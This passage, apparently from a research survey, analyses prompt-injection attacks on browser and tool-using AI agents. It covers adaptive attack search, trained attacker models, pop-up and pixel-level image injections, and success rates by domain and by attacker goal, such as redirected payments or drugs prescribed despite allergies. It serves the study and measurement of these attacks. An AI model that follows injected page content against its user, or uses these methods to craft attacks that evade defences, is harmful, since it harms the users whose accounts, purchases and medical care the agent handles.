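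A search that always edits its latest text can get stuck on variations of one idea. BrowseSafe-Adapt therefore groups earlier candidates by strategy and by the part of the goal they failed to reach. It chooses more often from groups that have come close to the goal or that it has rarely tried, and sometimes starts again from the original injection.

The researchers ran the attack on 1,024 tasks for each of seven models, with up to 64 attempts per task, including the first, which used the original text. The last two columns of the table divide the adapted attacks by type of goal.

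| Model | Original injection | After adaptation | Goal: changed state | Goal: changed answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 2.05% | 30.66% | 7.90% | 40.57% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.49% | 65.23% | 28.52% | 81.43% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.59% | 78.81% | 59.45% | 86.00% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.93% | 92.87% | 83.51% | 96.86% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 4.00% | 93.55% | 82.13% | 98.00% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 2.93% | 95.02% | 90.03% | 96.86% |
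| Kimi K2 | 0.59% | 95.41% | 91.41% | 97.00% |

The original injections alone would have been a poor guide to which models are robust. Kimi K2 and Claude Haiku 4.5 followed them equally rarely, and less often than Sonnet 5. After adaptation, Kimi was the easiest target of the seven models and Sonnet 5 was by far the hardest. Many of the original texts are probably too crude to work on any recent model, so a low success rate may only mean that the attacker made little effort.

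Some of the increase could come from repetition, because the table compares one attempt with as many as 64. GPT-5.5 followed the original text in 0.49% of tasks, so by the formula for independent attempts, repeating that text 64 times would have succeeded at least once in at most about 27% of tasks. The adapted rate was 65.23%, so the revisions must have helped. They must also have helped against Haiku and Kimi, for which repetition alone would have produced a rate of at most about 32%. For DeepSeek and the two Gemini models, the upper limit is between 85% and 93%, which is too close to the adapted rates to show whether the revisions helped.

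For Sonnet 5, the same calculation gives 73%, more than twice the rate the attacker reached with revisions. The attacker's attempts clearly did not have equal and independent chances of success. A minority of tasks were vulnerable, and on the others the attacker failed up to 64 times in a row.

The vulnerable tasks were largely the same for all the models. In 284 of the 1,024 tasks, the attack succeeded against all seven, though the search had run separately for each. Sonnet 5's rate corresponds to 314 failed tasks, and in about 90% of those, the other six models all failed too. If success against one model were independent of success against the others, the share would have been about 40%. Something about the page, the task or the goal must make these cases easy to attack, but the overall rates do not show what it is.

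### Changed answers and changed states

An attacker might want the agent to tell a user shopping for a kettle that kettle B has the best reviews, which changes only the agent's answer, or to order kettle B, which changes the state of the user's account. Adapted attacks succeeded against Sonnet 5 about five times as often when the goal was to change the answer as when it was to change the state, and against GPT-5.5 nearly three times as often. For Kimi K2, the two rates were only six percentage points apart.

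A lack of skill probably doesn't explain the gap. DeepSeek V3.1 and Kimi K2 achieved about nine in ten of the state-changing goals, so the actions were possible in the sandbox, and Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.5 are generally more capable models. Their developers more likely trained them to be careful with actions. Several models in McCauley and colleagues' tests showed a similar difference. Before acting, a model also has another chance to check what it is about to do against the user's request.

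A false answer is harder to guard against, because the agent's job is to report what the page contains. If an injected passage presents a wrong price as a correction, the model can repeat it without doing anything that looks unauthorised, and the user may then act on it. A false answer can do as much harm as a changed setting, for example if it contains a wrong dose or a link to a phishing site.

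The mix of goals affects the overall rates. The percentages imply that about 700 of the 1,024 goals required only a changed answer and about 290 a changed state. With the opposite mix, Sonnet 5's overall rate would have been below 20%. The rates for changed states matter most to someone who lets an agent make purchases, while those for changed answers are more relevant to someone who uses it to look things up.

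### Attackers trained against hardened models

Developers now use adaptive attacks to train their own models. Wallace and colleagues trained GPT-Red, an attacking model, at the same time as a group of defending models. GPT-Red earned a reward for a valid attack, and the defenders earned one for resisting the attack and finishing their original task. As the defenders improved, GPT-Red had to find new methods. It found working attacks on all of OpenAI's GPT-5 models up to GPT-5.5. In scenarios from a 2025 prompt-injection competition, it succeeded more often than the human participants. OpenAI then used GPT-Red to train GPT-5.6, which it describes as its most robust model so far.

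An agent that resists one trained attacker may still be vulnerable to another. *Climbing the Hill* (2026) trained attacking models against increasingly difficult targets, starting with the small GPT-5-nano and moving on to two versions of GPT-5.6, Luna and Terra. The order probably matters because an attacker that never succeeds has no successes to learn from. The trained attackers then succeeded against both versions of GPT-5.6 in all four domains of AgentDojo, a benchmark not used in their training. Neither a fixed attack nor the untrained attacking model succeeded once. Both studies cover agents that use tools, and web pages were only one of several places where an injection could appear.

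### Whether a real attacker could test so often

A researcher can reset the sandbox, read the agent's log and try again 63 times. Whether a criminal could do the same depends largely on the agent. Anyone can install Browser Use, connect it to a commercial model and run it on a copy of a shop's website. *MUZZLE* assumes this kind of preparation. Its attacker studies the agent offline by reading the messages between the agent's software and the model, and needs only an ordinary user account on the real site. A representative successful search took about 15 minutes, so time would not be much of an obstacle.

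*MUZZLE* assumes that the same method works for proprietary agents. This assumption is less convincing for agents that run on their provider's servers, because those messages never pass through the customer's network. An attacker could open an account and watch what such an agent does, but would get less feedback. The provider could also notice a long series of failed injections and close the account or change the model before the attack was ready.

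Published attacks often use more feedback than a real attacker may have. GPT-Red frequently received the probabilities that the defending model assigned to its tokens, which a customer may not be able to obtain. *SIR*, an attack on agents that operate a whole computer, uses the agent's actions, the screen and any reasoning the model returns. Its researchers acknowledge that this is more than ordinary black-box access. Someone who plants an attack in a product review on a live site sees none of this, and might at best notice a few extra sales of the product.

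An adaptive attack can also fail because it has too few attempts. In *Domain-Conditioned Safety in Frontier Computer-Using Agents* (2026), an automated attacker searched through strings of random tokens, with five attempts at each combination of task and starting text, and never succeeded against the browser agents. The researchers do not take this as evidence that trained attackers would fail, because trained attackers make far more attempts and use better methods.

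The attacker also has to guess the user's request. BrowseSafe-Adapt keeps the same task through all 64 attempts, so the final text may work only for that task. LoginTrap avoids this problem by asking for something that fits almost any task, as the most successful advertisement in *AdInject* did.

An attacker who cannot test on the exact target has to prepare the text on another model and hope that it transfers. *Learning to Inject* treats this as the realistic case, because an attacker usually cannot observe a victim's agent. The evidence on transfer is mixed. AdvAgent's texts mostly failed on a second model. In *It's a TRAP! Task-Redirecting Agent Persuasion Benchmark for Web Agents*, injections that had worked on GPT-5 also worked on the other models in 82.5% of cases on average, compared with 39.1% for those that had worked on DeepSeek-R1. These injections were written by hand and not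 fitted to any one model, which may be why they transferred better than AdvAgent's.

General lessons may transfer between models better than finished attack texts. After each failed attack, SIR has a language model identify why it failed and write a plain-English principle for later attacks. With up to ten attempts per case, SIR succeeded in 54% of 50 cases against Claude Opus 4.6, 24% against Claude Opus 4.8 and 28% against Gemini 3.5 Flash. The benchmark's fixed attack text succeeded in 4% of cases against Opus 4.8 and 0% against Gemini 3.5 Flash. Principles learned from attacking Opus 4.6 also improved attacks on the other two models without further learning. An attacker could therefore practise on an accessible agent and need fewer attempts on the real target.

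The adapted rates in *BrowseSafe++* apply best to an attacker who has a working copy of the agent and a good idea of what its user will ask. Even for that attacker, the rates count every task for which the search found a text that worked once. That text may not work again when the victim's agent reads it in a new run.

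## Injections seen through screenshots and images

Many agents receive a screenshot of the page, with or without its text. An attacker can put words in the screenshot for the model to read, which a person looking at the screen could also read. An attacker can also change the colours of some pixels very slightly, in a pattern computed to make the model choose a particular action. A person would probably not notice these changes.

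### From a screenshot to a click

A model that works from a screenshot usually outputs coordinates or the number of an element. To put kettle A in the basket, it might output the position of the basket button, which the software scales to the real screen and clicks. To search, the model outputs the text to type. *SnapGuard* (2026) describes agents where the model describes the action in words and the software finds the matching place on the screen.

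The model's answer often contains reasoning as well as an action, but the software extracts the action and discards the rest. *Adversarial Images Hijack Web Agents from Visual Grounding to Browser Execution* (Han, Li and colleagues, 2026) calculates that on average about 87% of the tokens in an answer had no effect on what the browser did. An image can therefore change how a model describes a page without changing where the agent clicks.

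Words inside an image file do not appear in the page's HTML or accessibility tree unless someone has added a description, so a filter that checks only the page's text will miss them even though the model can read them in the screenshot. Optical character recognition would help detect readable words, but not pixel patterns computed to influence the model, because those contain no words.

Filters that check only screenshots have the opposite weakness. Zhang, Zhong and colleagues (2026) point out in *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* that a screenshot shows a button's label but not the address it leads to.

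### VPI-Bench

*VPI-Bench* (Cao, Lim and colleagues, 2025) tested readable injections in 306 cases on imitations of Amazon, Booking.com, BBC News, a messaging service and an email service. The injections appeared in pop-ups on the first three sites, and in chat messages and emails on the other two. The attacker knew neither the agent nor the user's request, and had goals such as making the agent leak private data, alter files or send messages.

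Two of the eight agents were Claude models running in Anthropic's computer-use software, which works from screenshots and can operate a whole computer. The other six were models running in Browser Use. Three language models judged each run by majority vote. The table gives the share of cases in which the agent completed the attacker's goal, averaged over three runs.

| Agent | Amazon | Booking.com | BBC News | Messages | Email |
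|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer use, Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 4.4% | 12.2% | 0.0% | 51.3% | 44.9% |
| Computer use, Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 31.7% | 36.7% | 16.7% | 46.2% | 37.2% |
| Browser Use, Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 100.0% | 98.3% | 96.5% | 16.7% | 36.7% |
| Browser Use, GPT-5 | 96.5% | 84.2% | 96.5% | 76.7% | 50.0% |
| Browser Use, GPT-4o | 87.7% | 84.2% | 49.1% | 60.0% | 40.0% |
| Browser Use, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 96.5% | 84.2% | 84.2% | 73.3% | 46.7% |
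| Browser Use, Llama 4 Maverick | 73.7% | 86.0% | 87.7% | 53.3% | 30.0% |
| Browser Use, DeepSeek-V3 | 79.0% | 75.4% | 82.5% | 70.0% | 41.7% |

The injected words were also in the page's HTML, so these rates do not measure vision alone. DeepSeek-V3 accepts only text, so it must have read the injections in the HTML, and it completed most of the attacks that began with a pop-up.

On the email site, Gemini 2.5 Pro started on the attacker's goal in 96.7% of cases when the user asked it to reply to emails, but in only 16.7% when the user asked for a summary. Replying already involves sending a message, so the difference fits the earlier finding that injections work best when they resemble the user's task.

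Some of the attacks were also too long for a weaker agent to finish. Zhang, Zhong and colleagues reran VPI-Bench's browser pop-ups with Qwen3-VL-8B, a small open model. The agent tried to follow the injected instructions in 98.8% of runs but completed them in only 35.1%. It succeeded in 59 of 63 runs when the attacker wanted only an upload, but in just 1 of 108 when it also had to delete or edit a file.

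### SecureWebArena

*SecureWebArena* (Ying, Shao and colleagues, 2026) compared six types of attack on six simulated sites, including a shop, a forum and a site for software projects. Direct injection and jailbreaks change the user's request. The other four types change the page through pop-ups, deceptive advertisements, distracting visual elements or injected text. The agents received a screenshot with numbered elements and a list of those elements with their text.

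The study tested nine models on 330 cases each, for 2,970 runs in total. Five were general-purpose models (GPT-5, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 3.7), two were optimised for use as agents (Seed-1.5-VL and GLM-4.5V), and two were trained specifically to operate graphical interfaces (UI-TARS-1.5 and Aguvis).

They measured failure at three stages:

- **Reasoning:** GPT-4o judged whether the agent's first written reasoning went along with the attack. It agreed with human experts on 85.5% of a sample of 200.
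- **Behaviour:** human experts checked whether the agent took an unsafe action at any point.
- **Outcome:** logs of the site's state showed whether the attacker's goal was achieved.

The averages below are calculated from the published outcome rates for the nine models. The last column shows how many percentage points the failure rate fell from the reasoning stage to the outcome stage.

| Attack | Outcome rates, lowest to highest | Average | Fall from reasoning to outcome |
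|---|---|---|---|
| Pop-up | 76.7% to 100.0% | 90.7% | 0.0 |
| Jailbreak | 35.3% to 80.0% | 58.0% | 30.5 |
| Deceptive advertisement | 3.3% to 93.3% | 50.0% | 0.0 |
| Direct injection | 3.3% to 63.3% | 40.4% | 9.7 |
| Distracting element | 23.3% to 50.0% | 34.1% | 2.6 |
| Injected text on the page | 0.0% to 46.7% | 27.8% | 17.0 |

Agents sometimes planned to follow injected text but stopped before a sensitive step. Aguvis initially went along with it in 53.3% of cases but never completed the attacker's goal. With pop-ups and advertisements, the failure rate did not fall between planning and completion, probably because these attacks usually need only a click, so the agent has little chance to reconsider.

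Ying and colleagues' results only partly support their conclusion that attacks on visual perception are generally more effective than attacks that work through meaning. Pop-ups were by far the most successful, but jailbreaks, which consist purely of text, did better than advertisements and distracting elements. Pop-ups may also succeed more because they are prominent than because they are visual, since they cover part of the page and require a response, while injected text can go unnoticed among other text.

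Training on graphical interfaces did not protect against pop-ups either. Only 3.3% of the advertisements succeeded against UI-TARS-1.5 and Aguvis, but 80.0% of the pop-ups succeeded against UI-TARS-1.5 and 76.7% against Aguvis. In one pop-up case examined closely, GPT-5 read the text correctly but produced reasoning that justified accepting the risk, while UI-TARS-1.5 simply reacted to the most conspicuous element on the screen.

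### Pop-ups adapted to a defence

The benchmark that Zhang, Zhong and colleagues published in November 2026 uses pop-ups that look like ordinary website notices and do not mention the attacker's goal. The harm comes from clicking a button, and the screenshot does not show where the button leads. Some buttons start a download, and others open an attacker-controlled page that prompts the agent to log in or grant a permission.

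The benchmark distinguishes three levels of hijacking:

1. **Diversion:** the agent reaches the attacker's page.
2. **Engagement:** it clicks, types or otherwise interacts there.
3. **Compromise:** it types into the login form, grants the permission or requests the file.

A program determines all three from web addresses, actions and server logs, so the benchmark doesn't need a model as a judge. Compromise can be more frequent than engagement because the downloads involve no second page and count only towards compromise. The criteria also don't quite require real harm, since any text typed into the login form counts, even if it isn't a password.

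The researchers ran Qwen3-VL-8B in two agents, one that received only screenshots and one that also received a list of the page's clickable elements. They tested each agent on 180 attack pages, with three runs per page.

| | Screenshot only | Screenshot and list of elements |
|---|---|---|
| Diversion, no defence | 93.3% | 100.0% |
| Engagement, no defence | 93.3% | 84.7% |
| Compromise, no defence | 92.0% | 89.3% |
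| Compromise, fixed pop-ups, average over defences | 78.2% | 81.4% |
| Compromise, adapted pop-ups, average over defences | 91.9% | 92.0% |

The averages cover 10 defences for the first agent and 11 for the second. Most of these defences hardly helped even against the fixed pop-ups, so adaptation could add little. Adaptation mattered most against defences that had worked. In the agent with the list of elements, it raised the compromise rate under one screenshot detector from 15.9% to 80.6%.

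The adaptive attacker knew how each defence worked but had no access to its weights, and could try at most ten versions of a page. The researchers then ran the chosen version three more times. The adapted rates therefore measure how often that version works in new runs, whereas the rates in *BrowseSafe++* count every task where the search succeeded at least once.

Pages that had worked in at least two of the three runs also transferred well to other models. Averaged over the defences, they compromised Gemma-4-12B in 84.1% of runs with the list of elements and 92.2% with screenshots only. For Muse-Glimmer-30B, the rates were 94.7% and 83.9%. A notice that looks normal does not depend on the quirks of one model, which may explain why these attacks transferred much better than AdvAgent's. All three models are fairly small and open, so the results are weak evidence about the strongest commercial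 agents.

### Small changes to pixels

For a pixel-level attack, the attacker looks for a change $\delta$ to the page's pixels $I$ that makes the desired action $a^*$ as likely as possible, while keeping the change small:

$$\min_{\delta}\; -\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log p\big(a^{*} \mid c_i,\, S(I+\delta)\big) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon$$

Here $c_i$ is the user's request and the agent's history in case $i$, and $S$ is the processing applied to the image before it reaches the model. The condition on the right means that no pixel's colour values may change by more than $\epsilon$. The objective resembles the one for universal GCG texts, but gradients are a much better guide for changing pixels than for changing words.

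*WebInject* (Wang, Bloch and colleagues, 2025) tested such an attack on agents built on five open models: UI-TARS-7B, Phi-4, Llama-3.2-11B, Qwen2.5-VL-7B and Gemma-3-4B. The tests used 500 synthetic and 212 real web pages, and the attack could change each colour value by at most 16 on a scale from 0 to 255. An attack succeeded if the model output exactly the action the attacker wanted, normally a click at a randomly chosen point. Average success rates ranged from 96.3% to 97.5%, while pop-ups with hand-written injections reached at most 34.5%.

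These figures apply to a very powerful attacker, who has the model's weights and can change the page's source code. The test covered single actions, not whole tasks, and the agents' action histories were random sequences. Wang, Bloch and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker may be unable to alter a highly trustworthy site such as Amazon.

Han and colleagues assume an attacker with less control over the page. This attacker also has the model's weights but can change only one image, such as a profile photo, and cannot know where it will appear. They tested six open models on 2,250 tasks and counted an attack as successful only if the browser clicked on the attacker's item. The average success rate over four agent configurations was 91.9%, compared with 17.4% for the best earlier attack. Success was lowest on home-services sites, where the pictures were often smaller.

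The agents rarely recovered after the wrong click. With SeeAct, the attack determined what the agent clicked in 90.0% of cases, and in 86.9% the agent went on to complete the resulting purchase, booking or choice of provider. The agent was still doing roughly what the user had asked, but with the wrong item.

### Scaling, cropping and secret models

The screenshot the model receives differs from the image the attacker prepared. The computer adjusts colours for the monitor, and the agent's software usually resizes the screenshot. Qwen2.5-VL, for example, rounds the width and height to multiples of 28 pixels. A smaller screen may also cut off part of the altered area. These changes can destroy a fine pattern, though readable words normally survive them. When Wang, Bloch and colleagues applied earlier attacks that ignored the colour adjustment, the success rate was 0.0% on all five models.

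*AgentHijack* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) measured how often an image-based attack succeeded at each stage, from the model's output to actual harm. The altered image, placed on pages that agents visited during harmless tasks, was meant to make the agent open a terminal and run a harmful command. Across 600 cases with five open models, the model's output contained the command in 84.5%, the software recognised the intended action in 47.0%, and the harm occurred in 20.3%. UI-TARS-1.5 produced the command every time but never caused the harm.

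Liu, Sun and colleagues attribute part of the loss to rendering, cropping, compression and small changes in layout. In a separate test, the image produced the command in 11 of 12 attempts in its original position and in none of 96 attempts in eight other positions.

Han and colleagues achieved much higher success rates, which shows that attackers can overcome these obstacles. Their images worked in different positions, but their attack also only required the agent to click one of several similar items. Running a command in a terminal takes more steps and has little to do with the user's task.

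Both studies relied on the weights of open models. Wang, Bloch and colleagues did not test closed models because an attack usually transfers well only if the change is computed on several open models at once, and they lacked the computing power for that. *Repeat-After-Me* (2026) reports high success rates for a visual injection against commercial models without access to their weights. Earlier visual attacks had been far weaker in that setting.

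### Screenshot agents and text agents

The evidence does not show that screenshot agents are more or less vulnerable overall than text agents. Several studies tested the same model on different forms of the page, but other conditions usually changed too.

| Comparison | Mainly screenshots | With more of the page's structure | Why it does not settle the question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang, Zhong and colleagues, no defence | 92.0% | 89.3% | Window size and login page layout differed |
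| Cao and colleagues, Sonnet 3.7 on Amazon | 31.7% | 100.0% | Only the screenshot agent had Anthropic's extra safeguards, and the cases differed |
| Cao and colleagues, Sonnet 3.7 on messages | 46.2% | 16.7% | As above, with only 23 cases split between the two agents |
| Han and colleagues, VisualWebArena | 95.8% | 96.2% | Both agents received the altered screenshot |

None of these studies compares a screenshot-only agent with a text-only one. In the calendar test in *It's a TRAP! Task-Redirecting Agent Persuasion Benchmark for Web Agents*, adding a screenshot to a text-only agent's input made no significant difference. But that agent completed only 12.5% of the user's tasks with text alone and 8.6% with the screenshot.

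As noted earlier, a GPT-4-Turbo agent clicked on a false virus alert less often when it also received the alert's text. This is the clearest sign of a difference, but the advantage largely disappeared when the pop-up mentioned the user's task.

Success rates from different studies are hard to compare because the studies measure success differently. WebInject's 97% is the share of attempts in which a model output one exact action. SecureWebArena bases its pop-up rates on the state of a simulated site, and VPI-Bench bases its rates on a vote among language models. The form in which an agent receives a page determines which attacks are possible. Pixel changes cannot affect an agent that receives only text, but an agent that receives both text and screenshots is exposed to pixel changes and hidden text.

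## Differences between finance, medicine and other domains

A hijacked agent can usually do more harm in a brokerage account than on a recipe website, so several research groups have reported attack success rates separately for finance, medicine and other domains. The rates often differ by tens of percentage points. It is hard to tell how much of the difference comes from the domain itself, because the attacks, the attacker's goals and the websites usually differ too.

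### AdvAgent's four domains

Xu and colleagues selected Mind2Web tasks in which a wrong action could have serious consequences. Mind2Web contains 2,350 tasks on 137 real websites. The table compares AdvAgent with two weaker attacks: InjecAgent, in which GPT-4 wrote the injections without feedback, and Agent-Attack, the older set of hand-written injections.

| Model and attack | Finance | Medicine | Housing | Cooking |
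|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4V, AdvAgent | 100.0% | 94.4% | 97.6% | 98.0% |
| GPT-4V, InjecAgent | 49.6% | 47.2% | 73.2% | 87.2% |
| GPT-4V, Agent-Attack | 26.4% | 36.0% | 61.2% | 58.0% |
| Gemini 1.5, AdvAgent | 99.2% | 100.0% | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| Gemini 1.5, InjecAgent | 11.2% | 11.6% | 67.2% | 22.0% |
| Gemini 1.5, Agent-Attack | 35.6% | 4.8% | 26.0% | 33.6% |

With GPT-4V, AdvAgent's four rates are within six points of each other, and finance has the highest. InjecAgent's rates are up to 40 points apart, with finance and medicine far below cooking. An attack that almost always works leaves little room for domains to differ. Suppose a stronger attack multiplies the odds of success by $k$ in every domain. A success rate of $p$ then becomes

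$$p' = \frac{kp}{1-p+kp}$$

If the odds of a successful attack were multiplied by $k = 50$, the success rates in InjecAgent would rise from 49.6% to 98.0% in finance and from 87.2% to 99.7% in cooking. Finance would still be harder to attack, but the gap would shrink from 38 points to less than two.

Results from weaker attacks are more informative about the domains, but the hardest domain differs between attacks. With Gemini, InjecAgent's success rate was lowest in finance, while Agent-Attack's was highest there. With GPT-4V, InjecAgent succeeded most often in cooking, yet AdvAgent succeeded in only 49.2% of cooking cases after the first of its two training stages. This suggests that cooking sites are not easy targets for every attack.

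AdvAgent's success rate with GPT-4V fell to 71% when Xu and colleagues placed the injections before the relevant page element. Most of the loss was in finance, where the rate fell to 26%, compared with 82% in medicine and 88% in both housing and cooking. Warnings in the agent's prompt also weakened the attack mainly in finance. Finance was AdvAgent's best domain, but also the one where its success depended most on the exact conditions. The layout of the finance pages may be the reason, but Xu and colleagues did not test this.

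The few injections that transferred from GPT-4V to Gemini were mostly medical. Of the 25 tried in each domain, 15 worked in medicine, 2 in cooking, 1 in housing and none in finance. Agent-Attack had performed worst in medicine with the same model.

### Sampling error with about 50 tasks

Xu and colleagues give only the total number of tasks, 240 for training and 200 for testing. An even split would put 50 test tasks in each domain, which is consistent with the published rates. The rates for moved injections are all multiples of 2%, and the main rates are all multiples of 0.4%, as five runs of 50 tasks would produce.

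For a success rate $p$ measured on $n$ independent tasks, the 95% margin of error is approximately

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

With a success rate near 50% and 50 test cases, the margin is plus or minus 14 points. The margin for a difference between two such domains is about 20 points, because both rates are uncertain. InjecAgent's 2.4-point difference between finance and medicine with GPT-4V is therefore too small to distinguish from chance. The rate was 24 points higher in housing than in finance (interval 5 to 42) and 38 points higher in cooking than in finance (interval 21 to 54).

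The normal approximation is inaccurate near 100%, so the 95% confidence intervals here for AdvAgent's success rates use the Wilson method. With 50 tasks per domain, the interval is 93% to 100% for the 100% rate in finance and 84% to 98% for the 94.4% rate in medicine. The intervals overlap, and these results give no good reason to think that AdvAgent works better in finance.

Running each task five times would reduce the noise from the agent's randomness but would not make up for an unrepresentative choice of tasks, so 250 such runs give less information than running 250 different tasks. The margins above assume that the extra runs add no information, so they are somewhat too wide.

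They are too optimistic in another way, because tasks on the same website are not independent. Mind2Web has 137 websites in 31 domains, or between four and five per domain on average. If each site contributes $m$ tasks and the outcomes on one site have a correlation of $\rho$, the effective number of tasks is

$$n_{\mathrm{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

If results on the same site had a correlation of 0.2, fifty tasks across five sites would give only about as much information as 18 independent tasks. The margin of error for a single rate near 50% would then be 23 percentage points. InjecAgent's difference between finance and cooking would still be significant, but its difference between finance and housing would not. The effect of moving AdvAgent's injections in finance is large enough to remain significant with or without this correlation. Even so, a result from about five finance sites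 may not hold for finance sites in general.

### Fourteen domains in DTap

*DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, May 2026) is a much larger comparison, covering 14 domains with copies of more than 50 services, including Gmail, PayPal and Salesforce. The agents mostly call tools instead of operating a browser, so the results apply to web agents only indirectly. For each attack, a program checks the final state of the environment, such as whether a payment has gone through.

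An automated attacker developed the attacks against an agent running GPT-5.1, revising them up to ten times. The researchers kept attacks that worked and ran them unchanged on other agents. The rates below are for indirect injection, with 200 attacks in finance, 222 in medicine and 82 in the browser domain, a copy of a large online shop. Claude Code, Google ADK, OpenClaw and the OpenAI Agents SDK are the software that runs the backbone models as agents.

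| Agent | Finance | Medicine | Browser |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Agents SDK, GPT-5.4 | 35.9% | 37.5% | 42.9% |
| OpenAI Agents SDK, GPT-5.2 | 40.4% | 47.2% | 24.8% |
| OpenAI Agents SDK, GPT-OSS-120B | 33.6% | 62.1% | 41.3% |
| Claude Code, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 7.1% | 51.7% | 4.5% |
| Google ADK, Gemini 3 Pro | 60.0% | 49.1% | 62.2% |
| OpenClaw, GPT-5.5 | 15.5% | 19.1% | 17.5% |
| OpenClaw, GPT-5.2 | 26.2% | 48.2% | 27.6% |
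| OpenClaw, DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 54.8% | 65.9% | 29.7% |

Attacks succeeded more often in medicine than in finance against seven of the eight agents, and the average success rates were 48% and 34%. The gap varies widely between agents. It is 45 points for Claude Sonnet 4.5, with a margin of error of about 8, and less than 4 points for GPT-5.5, well within the margin of 7. Gemini 3 Pro was more vulnerable in finance, by 11 points, but this is weak evidence of a real difference because the interval runs from 1 to 20 points and it is one borderline result among eight comparisons.

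Sonnet 4.5 was less capable in medicine, where more attacks succeeded, than in finance. It completed 66.4% of ordinary medical tasks and 94.9% of ordinary finance tasks. The effect of the agent's software also differed by domain. Running GPT-5.2 in OpenClaw instead of the OpenAI Agents SDK lowered its attack success rate by 14 percentage points in finance but raised it by one point in medicine.

The browser rates are the least precise of the three. Each published rate is an average across types of attacker goal, with each type counting equally however few tasks it contains. The percentages for each type are consistent with groups of 8 to 24 tasks. Sonnet's 4.5% corresponds to two successful attacks out of 82. GPT-5.4's 42.9% would be 37.8% if every task counted equally, because attacks succeeded most often in the smallest group, where the attacker wanted to delete saved passwords or otherwise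 tamper with the browser.

The selection of attacks also limits the domain comparison. Every attack had already worked on GPT-5.1, so the success rates in the table measure only how well attacks found on one agent transfer to others. A domain where the attacker needed ten rounds of revision counts the same as one where the first text worked. In customer relationship management, about 37% of attacks succeeded in the first round and more than 85% within three. Similar figures for finance and medicine would better measure how hard it is to find an attack in those domains.

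### Sensitive actions

Chen, Liu and colleagues suggest that attacks succeeded less often in payment, shopping and travel environments because agents may be more careful when an action is sensitive. Agents in these environments often ignored even obvious injections. Sonnet 4.5's low rate in finance is consistent with this explanation, as are the results for Claude Opus 4.6 in Claude Code, where only 0.6% of finance attacks succeeded.

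But Gemini 3 Pro failed in 60.0% of finance cases and 84.2% of travel cases, the latter its highest rate in any of the 14 domains. Caution about money and bookings seems to come from how some developers train their models, rather than being a general feature of agents. The adaptive attacks in *BrowseSafe++* support a similar conclusion, because only some of the models resisted attempts to change an account much better than attempts to change an answer.

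Agents also don't seem to be most careful where the harm would be greatest. In one group of medical attacks, attackers tried to make the agent prescribe a drug to which the patient was allergic. This succeeded in 60.0% of cases with Opus 4.6 in Claude Code, which resisted nearly all the finance attacks and almost never sold a user's shares without permission. The rate was 66.7% for Sonnet 4.5 and 10.0% for GPT-5.4. Opus often accepted a bad reason for overriding an allergy. Chen, Liu and colleagues suspect that safety training has neglected allergy checks, since models also followed many plain requests to ignore an allergy.

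### Goals that look like ordinary work

The type of goal explains more of the variation. The table gives average success rates for selected goals across nine agents in finance and eight in medicine. Most of these averages are calculated from each agent's published rates.

| Domain | Attacker's goal | Average success |
|---|---|---|
| Finance | Trade a larger quantity than the user asked for | 40.7% |
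| Finance | Sell instead of buy, or the reverse | 38.5% |
| Finance | Sell shares without a request | 34.1% |
| Finance | Redirect a legitimate payment | 24.3% |
| Finance | Buy shares without a request | 20.7% |
| Finance | Sell everything and transfer the money | 3.2% |
| Medicine | Prescribe an unnecessarily expensive drug | 75.4% |
| Medicine | Change the diagnosis | 57.2% |
| Medicine | Order an unnecessary high-cost test | 50.0% |
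| Medicine | Prescribe a drug despite an allergy | 44.9% |
| Medicine | Collect unnecessary private data | 16.7% |
| Medicine | Order an excessive number of tests | 6.3% |

Attack success rates vary much more within finance and within medicine than between the two. Adding more attempts to empty portfolios to a benchmark would make finance look safer, while adding more attempts to prescribe expensive drugs would make medicine look less safe.

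Chen, Liu and colleagues attribute the finance results to the overlap between the attacker's goal and the user's task. When the user has asked for a trade, an attacker who changes the quantity alters one argument of an action the agent was already going to take. To notice the change, the agent has to compare that argument with the user's request. When the user has asked for a research note, emptying a portfolio is not a plausible step, so the agent has more reason to refuse. The near-target attacks that Gong and colleagues tested on AgentDojo are based on the same idea.

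Overlap with the user's task explains only some of the differences in the table. Redirecting a payment also changes a single argument, but it worked less often than selling shares without a request. Unrequested sales and purchases are equally far from the user's task, yet their success rates differ by 13 percentage points. Each of these groups has only about 15 attacks, so a few unusually effective texts could produce such gaps. Emptying a portfolio also takes more steps than changing a quantity, and some agents may have failed partway through.

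In medicine, the attackers' goals that succeed are mostly choices that a doctor might defend. In one case, an agent running GPT-5.4 had to diagnose a patient with haemorrhoids. The attacker had added a false hospital policy to the description of a tool for ordering tests. The agent made the right diagnosis but also ordered a colonoscopy and an MRI scan, although a simple examination had already shown the cause. An extra scan looks like caution, unlike twenty unnecessary tests, which would look like an error. Agents may also choose expensive drugs and scans without any attack, so measuring how much the injections added would require a baseline from runs without injections.

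Attacks with privacy goals had low success rates on average, which Chen, Liu and colleagues attribute to the emphasis on privacy in safety training. Sonnet 4.5 was an exception and collected unnecessary private data in 56.7% of cases, while GPT-5.4 never did.

A domain's attack success rate can depend strongly on the attacker's goals, as DTap's research domain shows. Its user tasks are harmless, such as finding related papers, but the attacker's goals concern chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and developers specifically train models to refuse help with these. The average success rate was about 10%, and Sonnet 4.5 resisted every attack. A research agent might be far easier to manipulate if the attacker only wanted it to cite a particular paper.

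### A clinical application outside the browser

*Why Trust Your Agent?* (Kearns, 2026) found a similar pattern in an application that writes medical reports, which is also not a web agent. Most of the five models tested were small, such as Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-4.1-nano. The attacker could write in free-text fields of a patient's record or in a database of reference X-rays. Some attacks were meant to change the report's finding on Covid-19, and others to leak data, misuse tools or replace the report.

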